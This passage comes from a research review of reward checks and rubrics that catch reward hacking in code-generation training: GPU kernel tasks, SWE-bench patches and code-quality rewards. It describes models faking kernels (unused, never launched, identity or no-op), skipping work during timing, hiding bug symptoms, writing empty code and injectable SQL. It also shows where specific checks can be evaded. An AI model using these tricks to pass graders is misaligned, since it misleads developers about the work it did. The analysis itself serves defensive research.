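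#### What the check can take credit for

Woo and colleagues also scored programs with and without the functionality check. Each figure below is the share of tasks with at least one correct program in ten attempts.

| Model | Level 1, checked | Level 1, unchecked | Level 2, checked | Level 2, unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoTriton | 57% | 87% | 1% | 94% |
| KernelLLM | 20% | 34% | 0% | 4% |
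| DeepSeek-R1 examples only | 54% | 60% | 13% | 67% |
| The same, then TritonRL's training | 78% | 81% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS examples only | 64% | 73% | 13% | 25% |
| The same, then TritonRL's training | 76% | 78% | 23% | 30% |

On Level 1, the check lowers AutoTriton's score by 30 points and the score of TritonRL's DeepSeek-R1 version by 3. This is good evidence that AutoTriton games these tasks much more than TritonRL does, but weaker evidence about how much TritonRL games them, because the same check shaped TritonRL's reward. A program that the judge wrongly accepts counts as correct in both columns, so a small gap could mean either that the kernels are genuine or that the judge fails to detect the fake ones. Human labels on a sample of the accepted programs would help settle this.

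On Level 2, the DeepSeek-R1 version had a gap of 54 points both before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised both scores by ten points but did not reduce the share of tasks that the model solved only with invalid code. The version with GPT-OSS examples had a gap of only 12 points before reinforcement learning. On these tasks, the choice of examples made far more difference than the check.

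This is probably because the reinforcement learning stage used only single-operation tasks. But when it used Level 2 tasks instead, the share with a valid program fell from 63% to 50%. Woo and colleagues suspect that successes were too rare to learn from, the usual weakness of a gate on hard tasks.

*TritonRL* concludes from its ablations that the reward design is essential, but none of its training runs removes the validity factor. The ablations change how the reward is divided between plan and code, the relative speed of the two updates, and the mix of tasks. Dividing the reward raised Level 1 correctness to 78%, compared with 65% to 75% for a single reward, so at least part of TritonRL's advantage over other models does not come from the validity factor.

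### Makora's six kinds of fake kernel

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effort at Makora, a company that builds tools for writing kernels. The researchers sorted the gaming they observed into six kinds. The last two columns of the table show the results of two simple checks on each kind, assuming the program contains no other kernel.

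| Kind | What the program does | `@triton.jit` present | Kernel reachable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operation and has no kernel | no | no |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | yes | **no** |
| Ghost optimisation | Calls its kernel only in a branch that never runs | yes | yes |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores the result | yes | yes |
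| Identity kernel | Copies PyTorch's result through a kernel | yes | yes |
| No-op kernel | Adds zeros to PyTorch's result or multiplies it by ones | yes | yes |

Reachability analysis works on the text of the program. It starts from the class the grader will call and collects every name in it. It then looks up the functions and classes with those names, collects the names inside them, and repeats this until it finds no new names. The program passes if at least one kernel's name is among those collected; otherwise, the reward is zero.

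This analysis can't quite ensure that the program launches a kernel, although Tehrani and colleagues describe it that way. In their example of a ghost optimisation, the program tests a condition that is always true and so calls PyTorch's attention function. The custom kernel's name appears in the other branch, so the analysis finds it even though that branch never runs.

A judge checks for the remaining four kinds of gaming, but only in programs that pass the reachability check. Its prompt lists the known kinds and has a further label for anything new. The judge is GPT-5, the same model that Makora was training, so the policy and its judge may share some blind spots. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* does not specify how the judge's verdict changes the reward.

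The rest of the reward limits what a fake can gain from an extreme speedup. For a correct program it is

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(1 + speedup − 1.8)),

and for an incorrect one it is 0. A correct kernel that matches the speed of PyTorch's compiler earns 0.55, one that is twice as fast earns 0.77, and no speedup can push the reward above 1. However, a program that leaves everything to the library and runs as fast as the compiled version would also earn 0.55 unless a check caught it.

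Makora also changed the test set by removing KernelBench problems with degenerate solutions, such as filling the output with a constant. A program that does this computes the required output, and it may even be the best answer to a badly designed task. Removing such problems is therefore better than asking a judge to reject a correct simplification.

On 264 problems with one attempt each, correctness rose from 43.7% for GPT-5 to 77.0% after training. The share of programs faster than PyTorch's compiler rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. These are large gains from a strong starting point, but they provide almost no evidence about the checks, because Tehrani and colleagues don't report how often the model gamed the tests or include a training run without the checks.

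Their experiment with different training sets shows how much other factors can affect the result. On 166 of the problems, GPT-5 started at 36.1%. Training on 100 randomly chosen problems raised this to 41.0%, while training on 100 problems from KernelBench itself raised it to 56.6%. The choice of problems alone made a difference of nearly 16 points.

### Recording which kernels run

In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge with an environment, KernelGym, that runs each program and records every Triton kernel it launches. A ghost optimisation fails this check because its kernel never runs.

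KernelGym also runs each program in PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, which exist because some operations behave differently in each. In one of the paper's examples, the model defined a kernel but never called it, and skipped the real computation in training mode, the default, so the program seemed very fast. KernelGym now times both modes and marks a program as incorrect "if it executes no Triton kernel in either mode". This wording is ambiguous, but the check has to require a kernel in each mode to stop a program that does its work in only one.

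The reward favours such programs. Each correct program earns 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3. A genuine kernel that runs at 0.8 times PyTorch's speed earns 1.8, a copy of the PyTorch program earns about 2, and a program that skips the work while it is being timed can earn up to 4.

Liu and colleagues ran the only ablation in these four papers that removes a check and changes nothing else. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same tasks, one with the check and one without. They scored both with the check on, counting only correct programs at least as fast as PyTorch. The copy trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 training steps, while the other kept improving well past that.

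This result supports crediting the check with part of the improvement, because training without it added fake kernels and the number of real ones also stopped growing. Caution is still warranted because the comparison seems to rest on one run per setting. Training and scoring also use the same check, which would count an identity kernel as real in both.

In a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the check, the share of gamed programs on Level 2 fell from about 20% to about 3%. On Level 1, the share was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton. Woo and colleagues' stricter check rejected 35% of AutoTriton's first attempts on Level 1. Some of those rejections may be syntax failures or the judge's mistakes, and the two teams sampled programs differently. But the 10% figure is probably an underestimate, because a launch record cannot be used to reject identity kernels, no-op kernels or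 kernels whose output goes unused.

### How much of the work must the kernel do?

Even a real kernel may perform almost none of the computation, which Liu and colleagues call lazy optimisation. In one Level 2 solution, the model wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left the rest to PyTorch. The solution ran the kernel and used its output, but the kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the GPU time.

It is hard to decide whether this is gaming. Woo and colleagues' judge classifies a solution as cheating if it leaves "any part of the computation" to high-level PyTorch functions. Yet their evaluation prompt allows the model to replace some operations with Triton kernels and leave others unchanged, so a model can follow its instructions and still be marked as cheating. This is probably why large general-purpose models did so badly on Level 2. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, dropped from 81% to 15% when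 Woo and colleagues applied the check. That drop therefore does not measure how often the model gamed the task.

The choice of rule can greatly change a model's score. Under Liu and colleagues' check, 30.6% of AutoTriton's Level 2 programs were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. Woo and colleagues gave AutoTriton ten attempts at each Level 2 task, and none of the programs met their version of this standard. They used a different GPU and a different prompt, but most of the difference must come from whether the rule lets a program leave some operations to the library.

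For most users, the more lenient rule seems better. PyTorch's convolution kernels have been tuned for years, so a custom replacement is likely to be slower. Liu and colleagues show a program that leaves a convolution to the library and combines the other operations into kernels that take up 86.15% of the GPU time. The program delivers a real speedup, but a strict judge would give it a zero, the same score as the copying program.

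Liu and colleagues handle this with a matter of degree. They measure the share of GPU time that a program spends in its own kernels and add it to the reward:

r = correct × (1 + min(speedup, 3) + share of time in own kernels)

They also discard most lazy samples before each update. They drop a program if the share is below 0.3, keep it if the share is above 0.4, and between those values keep it with a probability that rises with the share. Before these changes, the proportion of programs at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch levelled off after about 100 steps. More stable training did not raise that ceiling, but the two time-based measures did. The finished 8-billion-parameter model reached 20.0% on Level 2 by this standard, up from 5.6% before reinforcement learning.

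A share of running time has an obvious loophole, since a model can raise it by making its own kernels slower. Liu and colleagues expect the speedup term to outweigh this, and a short calculation mostly supports them. Let R be the PyTorch program's running time, K the time the new program spends in its own kernels, and L the time it spends on everything else. Below the cap, the two terms add up to

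R / (L + K) + K / (L + K) = (R + K) / (L + K).

This falls as K grows, as long as L is smaller than R, so slowing the kernels down lowers the reward unless the rest of the program already takes longer than the original.

The argument fails when the speedup exceeds the cap. Suppose R is 1 millisecond and L and K are both 0.1 milliseconds. The speedup is 5 but counts as 3, so the reward is 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5. If the model slows its kernels to 0.23 milliseconds, the speedup is still just above 3, the share rises to 0.7, and the reward rises to 4.7. Liu and colleagues note that speedups above 3 are uncommon for current models, so this may not matter yet. Rewarding the share only up to a fixed level would close most of the loophole.

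### Do these checks count as rubrics?

These checks are rubrics, though most are very small. Kevin's ban is a rubric with a single criterion and a veto. TritonRL has two vetoes, syntax and functionality, which act as a gate because they are multiplied by the correctness score. The judge applies five rules but returns one verdict for all of them, so they are not separate criteria in the reward. Makora similarly uses reachability as a veto and a judge's overall verdict as another check.

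The final version of Dr. Kernel comes closest to a full rubric. Alongside the metric, it has a veto on programs that launch no kernel and a weighted criterion for how much of the work the kernels do. Code checks both, so the reward needs no judge.

The evidence from kernels is therefore strongest for rubrics that are short lists of vetoes on implementation properties a program can verify. It shows much less about longer lists of weighted criteria that a language model has to judge. Kernels also make the central criterion unusually easy to state, because the task specifies which part of the program should be new. A recorder can then detect whether that part ran.

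### Timing a kernel and timing a system

A real kernel with an accurate speedup can still be of little use, because the speedup depends on how the grader measures it. Tehrani and colleagues exclude training tasks that take less than a millisecond, where noise and kernel launch overhead dominate the measurement. Liu and colleagues run only one job on each GPU at a time, since other jobs would distort the timing. Baronio and colleagues caution that Kevin's speedups hold only for the input sizes in the benchmark and for one type of GPU.

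The baseline matters too. PyTorch normally runs operations one by one, but its compiler can combine many of them automatically. Liu and colleagues scored their 14-billion-parameter model against both:

| Level 2 programs | Ordinary PyTorch | Compiled PyTorch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and at least as fast | 49.2% | 23.5% |
| Correct and at least 1.2 times as fast | 25.6% | 1.9% |

GPT-5's results fell similarly, from 28.6% to 3.6% on the stricter measure. The slower baseline gives credit for improvements that an existing tool would have made anyway. This isn't gaming by the model, and a criterion on the kernel's code can't correct for it.

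*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests kernels inside the software that would use them. Its 31 tasks come from accepted code changes in PyTorch and in vLLM and SGLang, two systems for running language models. Each generated kernel replaces the original in its framework and must then pass unit tests. Where possible, the benchmark also checks whether the AI model that relies on the kernel is still as accurate and measures how long the whole system takes to run.

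Tests of a single kernel can miss problems with memory management, distributed execution and other parts of the framework. They can also miss small numerical errors that become serious when a model uses the kernel many times. Even a large speedup in one kernel may hardly affect the speed of the whole system. If a kernel takes up 5% of the running time, making it twice as fast speeds up the system by only about 2.6%.

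The language models Huang and colleagues tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, had an average success rate of 18.71%. The generated kernels preserved the AI model's accuracy in 47.65% of cases, and the average system ran at about the same speed as before. These tasks also include fixing and extending existing kernels, so the low success rate does not mean scores on KernelBench come mainly from gaming.

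Huang and colleagues argue that end-to-end tests are hard to game, because making the whole system faster is the actual goal. For speed, that is a good argument if the accuracy tests would catch a kernel that saves time by skipping work. End-to-end tests are less practical as a training reward, because running an entire AI system for each of thousands of rollouts would be slow, and measurement noise can easily hide a gain of a few per cent. A developer could instead train on single kernels, with vetoes that take little compute, and run end-to-end tests on selected versions of the model without using the results in the reward.

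## Patches to real repositories

In a kernel task, the rubric writer knows in advance which part of the program has to do the computation. But developers could fix a bug in a large code base in several places and ways, so someone has to work out what every correct fix must do before the rubric can be written.

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives the unfixed code and an issue, usually a bug report, and returns a patch. The metric is a set of hidden tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the others are regression tests that should pass both before and after. A patch resolves the task only if it passes all of them.

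A model that can't see the tests can't hard-code their expected outputs, but it can still raise the metric by hiding a bug's symptom instead of fixing the cause. If the issue reports a crash, a patch that catches the error and returns an empty value may pass every test. To detect this, a rubric needs a criterion for what the code should do instead of crashing.

### Writing the rubric inside the repository

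Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent study the code before writing any criteria:

1. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets the issue and the repository from before the fix. It has 30 turns to search and read the code. It can't see the hidden tests, the developers' fix or the commit history.
2. It writes a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have).
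3. A judge, GPT-5, reads the issue, the criteria and one patch, and marks each criterion as met or not. It runs no code.
4. The patch's score is the weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight.

The criteria fall on four axes:

| Axis | Criteria | What they check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File change | 4–8 | The edits are small, in the right place and sufficient |
| Spec alignment | 3–6 | The patch does what the issue asks |
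| Integrity | 3–6 | No weakened tests, broad rewrites or needless new dependencies |
| Runtime | 3–6 | The change implies the intended behaviour when the code runs |

The judge's input excludes the rollout, because an agent's stated reasoning can sway a judge's verdict. Without the rollout, though, the judge can't distinguish an original fix from a copied one.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B each wrote 16 patches for every one of the 500 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks resolved when different methods chose one of the 16 patches.

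| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a fix written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A judge's direct rating of the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The hidden tests (best possible) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics scored 3.5 and 4.0 points higher than the direct rating, the strongest alternative. They closed 63% and 56% of the gap between a random choice and the best possible one. The 54.2% result has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the lead over the direct rating is probable but not certain.

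Access to the repository made the criteria more specific. For one task, a rubric based on the issue alone required a change to whichever file generates a certain piece of HTML, while the agent that had read the code named the class to modify. When rubrics were written without access, the share of tasks resolved fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. Specific criteria are easier to judge, but one that names a class rejects correct fixes made elsewhere.

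The choice of model to write the rubric mattered more than the choice of judge. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, about 54% of tasks were resolved with rubrics from the best models. With rubrics from Qwen3-32B, the rate was about 43%, only three or four points better than choosing at random. Using the smaller GPT-5 mini as the judge lowered the rate by only 1.6 points.

### Faults in patches that pass

In one task, the Python plotting library Matplotlib could crash when saving a figure that contained a smaller inset plot. This happened because the code that positions the inset received no renderer, the object that draws the figure. Qwen3-32B's patch returned a box of zero size whenever the renderer was missing or an error occurred. This stopped the crash and passed the hidden tests, but the layout code now ignored the inset when it cropped the figure. The rubric required the inset to keep its correct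 position and size, which the patch did not ensure.

The same rubric also contains criteria that a good fix could fail. Two of them require the patch to set `self.figure` before a particular call. A patch that supplied the missing renderer some other way would fail both.

Raghavendra and colleagues checked how often the flagged faults were real by examining patches, from a subset of 100 tasks, that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. Given the issue, the hidden tests and the developers' fix, GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful and 46% as low-utility. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a blog post on the same work, breaks down the useful part, with 17.5% concerning a missed root cause and 15.1% an unhandled edge case.

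The low-utility criteria were mostly over-specified, redundant or based on wrong assumptions about the tests. Not all of them are false alarms, since a redundant criterion can describe a real fault that another criterion already covers. However, a model from the same family as the judge labelled both the low-utility criteria and the useful ones. If those labels are accurate, nearly half of the criteria that counted against passing patches would give the policy no useful guidance in a training reward, and some would push it towards one particular implementation.

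### Criteria that any correct fix can meet

Gerek and colleagues kept the four axes, the weights and a judge that does not run code, but they added a rule that any correct implementation must be able to satisfy every criterion. They instruct the rubric writer not to name a location or method unless the issue requires it. Criteria about added tests or changelog entries get a weight of at most 1, because a correct fix can omit both.

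They scored 7,291 patches by fifteen systems and compared the scores with the results of the hidden tests. Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a patch that passes the tests scores higher than one that fails, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.826 over the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches. The scores ordered the patches perfectly on 27% of these tasks and did no better than chance on 9%.

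| Criteria used | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.826 |
| File change only | 0.773 |
| Spec alignment only | 0.766 |
| Runtime only | 0.760 |
| Integrity only | 0.583 |

The integrity criteria, which target cheating, barely separated the two groups. Raghavendra and colleagues saw the same pattern. We should expect this if most failing patches are honest attempts, because a patch can leave the tests alone and still not fix the bug. It also means we can learn very little from the good overall results about how well these criteria catch gaming.

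The rule against over-specification did not work completely. The developers' own fixes averaged 0.814, and 47 of the 500 scored below 0.5, so a gate at 0.5 would give no reward to almost one in ten of the fixes that the projects accepted. Conversely, 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch.

Three cases show why the scores and tests disagree:

| Task | What the patch did | Tests | Rubric score | Main reason for the disagreement |
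| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| django-14122 | Stopped default sort fields from affecting how a database query groups rows, but also dropped sort fields the user had asked for | Passed | 0.083 | The tests don't cover the second case |
| django-16667 | Caught the reported error and returned the fallback already used for other bad dates | Failed | 1.0 | A test demands a return value that the issue never mentions |
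| astropy-8707 | Added the requested feature, plus a malformed line that breaks the import | Failed | 0.943 | The judge missed a visible error |

The first case is a qualified success for the rubric. One criterion identified the real fault, but the patch lost most of its marks on other criteria, some of which required the developers' own method. A syntax checker could have caught the problem in the third case without a full test environment.

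Judges also make plain mistakes. In a fourth task, four patches consisted of the same effective change to a default setting, but the judge gave three of them 0.76 and the other 0.24.

When Gerek and colleagues generated new rubrics for the same tasks, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgements with one rubric. Training against a single rubric per task would therefore let the policy exploit whatever that rubric omitted.

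### Tests are not the truth either

All these figures rely on the hidden tests to determine which patches are correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives more detail on the audit that found faults in 59.4% of 138 selected tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the developers' solution. For example, one task is to make type hints appear in a diagram, but its tests import a helper function, `get_annotation`, that the issue never mentions. A patch that produces the right diagram without that function fails. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that the task did not describe.

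Auditing only tasks that models often fail is a good way to find overly strict tests, but it would miss most weak ones, because tasks that models pass with incomplete fixes would seldom enter the sample.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. OpenAI then withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. For 9.4% of the tasks, the issue human reviewers named most often was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. A separate review by agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put this figure at 4.1%. Both reviews covered only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed others.

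Faulty tests limit how well a good rubric can agree with them. Suppose 10% of the patches that pass are wrong and 10% of those that fail are right. Measured against the test results, a rubric that judged every patch correctly would have an AUROC of 0.90, while one that reproduced every test error would score 1. Agreement with tests is good evidence that a rubric measures something real, but beyond some unknown point, further agreement makes the rubric less useful for catching what the tests miss.

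The models that write and apply rubrics may also have memorised some tasks or their fixes. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the fix or exact task wording for some tasks. Gerek and colleagues found that their scores separated passing from failing patches better when the passing patches resembled the developers' fix (0.872) than when they did not (0.763). Memorised fixes could explain the difference, as could over-specified criteria.

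### Tuning a rubric on test verdicts

Gerek and colleagues also used tests to improve the instructions given to the rubric writer. They used GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt in response to its failures. Each version of the instructions produced rubrics for tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and a judge used these to score patches with known test results. If *S* is a patch's rubric score, the patch contributed

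- S, if it passed the tests
- 1, if it failed the tests and S was below 1
- 0, if it failed the tests and S was exactly 1.

This objective treats every test verdict as correct, which is a problem for a rubric that is supposed to catch gaming:

| Patch | Score that the tuning favours | Score it should get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, and passes | 1 | High |
| Hides the symptom, and passes | 1 | Low |
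| Incomplete, and fails | Anything below 1 | Partial |
| Correct, but a faulty test rejects it | Anything below 1 | High |

If the Matplotlib patch were in the tuning set, the tuning would favour a rubric that overlooked the badly placed inset, which would contribute 1, over one that took off 30% for it, which would contribute 0.7. In the last row, the tuning rewards any criterion that a correct patch fails, even an unreasonable one.

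The damage is probably limited because the tuning changed one set of general instructions, not the criteria for each task. General instructions can't include task-specific details, such as the fact that one Matplotlib test ignores the inset. They can make rubrics more lenient overall, but some leniency is welcome because so many criteria are over-specified. The tuned instructions include long warnings against over-specification.

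The rubric writer is also instructed to avoid criteria that require running the code and to prefer structural ones, such as whether the patch adds a certain conditional branch. This makes sense for a judge that reads only the patch, but in a training reward it would encourage the model to add branches that never run.

The tuning raised the objective from 0.838 to 0.897 on a validation set. Gerek and colleagues did not measure whether the tuned rubrics catch more or fewer shortcuts than the originals, and they acknowledge that their objective can reproduce distinctions made by imperfect tests. They suggest tuning on independent judgements of quality instead. An easier first step would be to add patches known to pass by a shortcut and label them as failures.

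### From selection to training

Best-of-16 selection can make a given kind of patch at most 16 times as common as in the model's ordinary output. In *Steering RL Training*, training raised the share of gamed answers from 0.09% to 79%. Choosing among 16 could have raised it to at most 1.44%, even with a scorer that always preferred gamed answers. Good selection results therefore show that a rubric can rank ordinary patches, but not whether it would still work during training. Raghavendra and colleagues leave reward hacking in training to future work.

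Rubrics may also become less useful as models improve. In the data from Gerek and colleagues, the weakest system's passing patches scored 0.480 higher on average than its failing ones, while the gap for the strongest system was only 0.062. Faulty tests may explain some of that narrowing, since a strong system's remaining failures probably include many correct patches that the tests wrongly reject.

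Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, tried Agentic Rubrics on two newer models, choosing among eight rollouts:

| Model | Random choice | Agentic Rubrics | Best possible | Tasks with a tie for the top score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 58.6% | 62.8% | 76.2% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 64.5% | 65.6% | 78.6% | 88.8% |

The rubrics closed 24% and 8% of the gap between random and best possible, far less than in the original study. The newer models appear to have written their own rubrics, so weaker rubric writers may explain part of the drop. The ties in rubric scores would also matter in training, because the metric would then determine the ranking.

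#### Features of the rollout

A rubric can also describe how the agent worked. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Critic Rubrics, a set of 24 features developed at OpenHands, which makes a coding agent. Thirteen are problems with the agent's behaviour, such as skipped tests or an incomplete implementation. Nine describe the user's response, such as a request to undo the work, and two describe infrastructure failures.

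OpenAI's o3 model labelled about 150,000 stretches of real work with these features. A small model, the critic, then learned to predict both the labels and whether the agent's code survived into the final merged version. Only about 4% of the examples had a survival label, so the rubric supplied most of the training signal.

On tasks where some of the eight rollouts succeeded and others failed, using the critic to pick a rollout resolved 73.8% of them, compared with 57.9% for picking at random. A critic trained only to predict survival reached 63.6%. The rubric helped with selection, but none of its 13 behavioural problems specifically covers edited tests, stored answers or copied fixes.

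Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose examples for fine-tuning Qwen3-Coder. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks the model resolved rose from 46.6% to 47.8%, a gain of six tasks. Examples chosen by actual code survival raised the share to 50.4%. The model only imitated a fixed set of examples during this training, so it had no opportunity to learn what the critic overrates. Wang and colleagues warn that relying on the critic's score alone could lead to reward hacking.

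#### Rubrics as the reward

Yao and colleagues provide more direct evidence from reinforcement learning with a rubric reward. In preliminary experiments, a relatively weak model wrote rubrics for the current task and stage of work, and training on these rubrics worked less well than training on test results. They give no figures, but the finding fits the poor results of weak rubric writers in selection.

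Yao and colleagues then had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the rubrics before training began. It compared earlier rollouts for each task with their test results and wrote criteria to explain the difference. They kept a new version of a rubric only if it agreed better with the tests, and they adjusted its weights to improve that agreement. They ran no tests during training. Each rollout stopped after 40 turns, and a judge scored the unfinished work.

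| Training of Qwen 3.5 9B | Test tasks resolved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 44.5% |
| Test reward, complete rollouts | 49.7% |
| Test reward, learning only from the first 40 turns | 49.8% |
| Rubric reward, first 40 turns | 51.6% |

Training with the rubric reward scored 1.9 points higher than training with the test reward and used 52.7% fewer tokens. The lead is uncertain because the reported margins of about one point cover variation between repeated evaluations but not between repeated training runs. Denser feedback probably explains part of the lead. Under the test reward, 34.3% of groups had identical results and so gave the model nothing to learn from, while only 9.9% of groups were too similar for the rubric judge to compare.

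Yao and colleagues measured success with the benchmark's own tests, so their results don't show whether the rubric reduced gaming. Rubrics selected for agreement with tests may also miss the same faults as the tests. But the rubric was far from a copy of the tests, since during training they agreed on which of two rollouts was better in only 60.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The disagreements could be mistakes by the judge, good early work that later failed, or faults that the tests missed, and the experiment can't distinguish between these.

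*SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a similar reward, in which an agent writes criteria for each issue about where to edit, what kind of change to make, and whether the work is orderly and stays within a step budget. Criteria about orderly work give frequent feedback, but an agent can meet them and still produce a patch that only hides the symptom.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends running the code as the primary reward wherever repository tests exist, and using other signals only as auxiliaries. This seems right for rubrics too, since a judge gave a score of 0.943 to a patch that broke the import. The rubric is most useful for comparing patches that already pass, because the test results don't separate patches that fix the bug from those that only hide its symptom. Since many generated criteria are over-specified, a person should review any that act as vetoes,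 and the rest should have only modest weights.

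## Code quality and research replication

A repository's hidden tests can at least show whether a patch fixes the reported bug. For other tasks, the available metric covers much less of what the user wants. A program can pass every test and still be insecure or hard to maintain, and a research agent can produce the right graph without running the experiment. The rubric then has to supply much more of the reward, which increases the incentive to satisfy it with useless work.

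### Clean code that does nothing

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained models with REAL, a method that rewards code for passing automatic quality checks as well as tests. One check looks for security faults by tracing how data moves through a program. For example, it reports a fault if text typed by a user reaches a database query without a safeguard, because an attacker could then type commands for the database to run. Another check uses MyPy to find missing or inconsistent type annotations in Python.

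The quality reward is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. REAL's overall reward is a weighted average of the quality reward and the share of unit tests passed, except that code that doesn't run gets −1.

In early experiments, Yao, Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for code quality alone. The model learned to write empty programs or comments, which contain nothing for a detector to flag. Later they trained separate models on tests alone, on quality alone and on both. The tables show the two most lopsided results, as shares of the test tasks.

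Programming problems with type checks (APPS+), model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Reward | Passes all tests | No defect found | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| Tests and quality | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |

Database queries (SafeSQL), model with 7 billion parameters:

| Reward | Passes all tests | No defect found | Both |
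| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Quality only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and quality | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

The two rewards fail in opposite ways when used alone. On the programming problems, rewarding only quality produced code that was almost always clean but almost never worked. On the database tasks, rewarding only test results raised the pass rate by 22 points, but the detector found a fault in 94% of the programs, up from 12%. Pasting the user's text straight into a query is probably the easiest way to get the right rows, which are all the tests check.

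Insecure code does fetch the data, unlike fake code, but it gets its reward in the same way as a fake GPU kernel, by passing a metric that doesn't measure how the code works. The two parts of the reward therefore complement each other, since the tests discourage empty code and the rubric discourages code that passes the tests by unacceptable means. If both parts have equal weight, code that satisfies only one scores 0.5, while clean, working code scores 1.

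Rewarding quality alone doesn't always lead a model to produce empty code. On the same programming problems, the quality reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of clean programs from 15.8% to 94.4%, while its pass rate fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%. A model that can already write correct annotations has little need to delete the code they belong to. The smaller model was much less capable, so deleting or gutting the program was probably the easier way for it to avoid errors.

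### A quality score checked by people

Robeyns and Aitchison put more weight on quality than on tests. Their analyser runs several checking tools over the code, looking for problems with maintainability, security, performance and reliability. Each finding has a weight from 0.5 (for information only) to 10 (critical). If W is the total weight of the findings, then

quality = 1 / (1 + W)

reward = 0.2 · format + 0.3 · tests passed + 0.5 · quality.

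A single finding of medium severity has a weight of 2.5 and cuts the quality score to 0.29.

The researchers trained three small models with GRPO on 200 Python problems created with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, because standard benchmark problems were too self-contained to reveal faults in areas such as error handling or password storage. The table compares each model's results on held-out problems with those of a control trained without a quality reward.

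| Model | Quality score, control → quality reward | Tests passed, control → quality reward | Value of the control's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 56.7% → 69.0% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 60.1% → 60.9% | 0.61 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 30.5% → 21.7% | 0.49 |

Quality rose for all three models, but OLMo's pass rate fell by more than a quarter. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that quality improved without any loss of correctness.

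The last column suggests a possible reason. It adds 0.3 times the control's pass rate to 0.5 times its quality score, which is what its average output would earn from those two parts of the reward. A program that does nothing and triggers no findings would earn 0.5 from the same parts, and OLMo is the only model whose ordinary attempts would earn less than that. Three models are too few to establish this explanation, and Robeyns and Aitchison don't describe how OLMo's programs failed. Still, a developer can calculate this before training, and if real attempts earn less than empty code, the tests need more weight.

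To check for gaming, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people 159 pairs of Qwen solutions, one from the control and one from the model trained with the quality reward. The pairs were unlabelled and in random order, and the raters chose the snippet they thought was higher quality. They preferred the quality-trained model's output in 78.6% of pairs (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

This is good evidence that the score measures something people recognise as quality. It is weaker evidence against gaming, because the raters weren't asked to check whether the code worked and could have preferred a tidy program that gave the wrong answer. The comparison also covered only Qwen, whose correctness had improved most, when OLMo would have been more revealing.

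### Gains measured with the training instrument

The quality figures for REAL come from the same detector that supplied the reward. A perfect score could mean that the code is secure, or that the model has learned to write code that this detector does not flag. The detector errs on the side of false alarms, so it may also have steered the model away from some safe code that is hard to analyse.

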